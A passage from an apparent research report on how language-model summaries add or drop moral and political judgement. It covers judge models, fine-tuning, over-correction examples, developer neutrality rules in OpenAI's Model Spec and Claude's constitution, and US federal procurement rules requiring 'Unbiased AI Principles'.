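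The researchers suggest that Gemma's judge did badly because it was much smaller than the other two. The judging instructions may also have contributed, because they required both a neutral tone and the source's original sentiment, which conflict whenever the source takes a side. A judge that prioritises tone will choose the summary that has lost the most judgement. For stance leakage, the judge should instead be instructed to choose the summary whose judgements best match the source's, including who makes them.

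### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes sense only if the practitioner can train the model and the same fault persists after simpler remedies. The training set should pair each report with a restatement that people have checked for judgements added or lost. For DPO, each report needs two restatements that differ mainly in that one adds a judgement, with the faithful one marked as preferred.

Two results described earlier suggest that training can reduce added judgement. Retraining Tulu-3 8B with pairs that rewarded faithful summaries roughly halved its faithfulness gap, and systems with extra training on short BBC summaries framed the news less often. Neither experiment measured judgements of the parties to a conflict.

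If every training example has a neutral source, the model may learn to write blandly instead of faithfully. About half of the examples should therefore come from sources that take sides, with equal numbers favouring each party. The people who write the examples should also have opposing sympathies, since the model will learn any slant they share.

Training a small classifier to detect added judgement, without changing the summariser, takes fewer resources. Liscio and colleagues trained their best-performing classifier on about 340 annotated articles, and it was much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries.

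### Over-correction

Suppose an investigator's report says that Belmoran troops murdered 12 prisoners and calls this a disgrace to the army. The summary "Twelve prisoners died in Belmoran custody" adds no judgement, but it is a bad summary because it leaves out that the troops killed the prisoners and that the investigator condemned it. A reader could think the prisoners died of illness.

A summary that leaves out an investigator's condemnation is unfaithful, even if the coder thinks it unfair, because the summary should convey what the investigator said. The omission is worse when the condemnation is well founded, because it then protects whoever was responsible.

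Plain prompts already cause models to lose moral framing that was in the source. This was the experts' most common complaint about the plain prompt in the study by Liscio and colleagues. In one example from the study, an article quotes environmental groups strongly condemning an American climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate, but it leaves out how strongly they objected. The experts were looking for moral framing, so their complaints don't show how often ordinary summaries lose it.

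Over-corrected summaries can score well on some measures. In another FairNews example, Donald Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani objected to the jailing of Paul Manafort, saying that jail was for someone "trying to kill witnesses, not just talking to witnesses". The summary reduced this to Giuliani's view that Manafort's actions were not severe enough for imprisonment. The share of neutral sentences rose from 38% in the articles to 44% in the summary, which scores as an improvement under the neutralisation measure, even though Huang and colleagues describe the summary's language as sanitised.

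A summary can add judgement to a neutral source or omit judgement from a slanted one. These errors should be measured separately, and the right balance between them depends on what the model will summarise. Suppose an instruction reduces additions from 6% to 3% of summaries of neutral sources, but raises omissions from 10% to 25% of summaries of slanted sources. If both errors are equally bad, the instruction does more harm than good when slanted sources make up more than a sixth of the total. It might suit a service that summarises only news-agency reports, but not one that also summarises editorials, speeches and human-rights investigations.

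### What developers tell their models

AI companies have written rules about neutrality, but these mostly concern a model's own answers rather than its restatements. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, meaning defaults that a user can change.

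Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed across the political spectrum and to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data. It could therefore affect summaries even when the user's prompt doesn't mention neutrality.

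A preference for neutral terms should discourage a model from adding "savagely" to a neutral report. But when a source calls something a "terrorist attack" in its own voice, the same preference could lead the model to write "attack by militants" in its summary. A rule for restatements would require the model to add no loaded terms and to keep the source's, with attribution. Testers can put that rule in the prompt themselves. The companies' documents describe intended behaviour, so testers still have to measure what the models do.

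### US procurement rules

The US federal government now also requires political neutrality in the language models it buys. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 set out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

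*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, explains how agencies should apply these principles. Every new contract for a language model must require compliance with them, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. At a minimum, agencies must ask the vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the results and methods of bias tests. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

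Agencies have begun to put this into practice. The Department of Energy has told its contracting staff to include the requirements in their planning and solicitations (*Unbiased AI Principles*, 2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, issued a standard contract clause on 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, the clause took effect on 19 October and includes changes that some industry groups had requested.

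Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft of the clause covered models that process government data, but not those built into common products such as word processors. The draft required contractors to develop and monitor models in line with the two principles. Contractors would owe the costs of removing a model only if GSA ended the contract because they failed to fix a problem after written notice. The draft also dropped an earlier reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

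None of the principles mentions faithfulness to a source. If a model unintentionally adds the word "aggressive" to a summary of a war report, it probably doesn't break the ban on intentional judgements. However, an agency could argue that stating a disputed accusation as fact breaks the truth-seeking principle. Faithfully summarising a partisan document should be acceptable, because the user has asked for its contents. But a cautious vendor might tune its model to remove partisan language from everything, which would cause neutralisation.

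The privacy group EPIC and its coalition partners objected more broadly to a draft of the clause, arguing that "ideological neutrality" is undefined and that enforcing it could make models less accurate. They also warned that the government could use its own benchmarks to judge compliance, which would let an administration press developers to suit its politics. A published test with a fixed coding rule would reduce that discretion. The memo already lets agencies ask for bias-test results, so an agency that uses a model to summarise foreign news could request rates of added and lost judgement and results from swapped-actor pairs.
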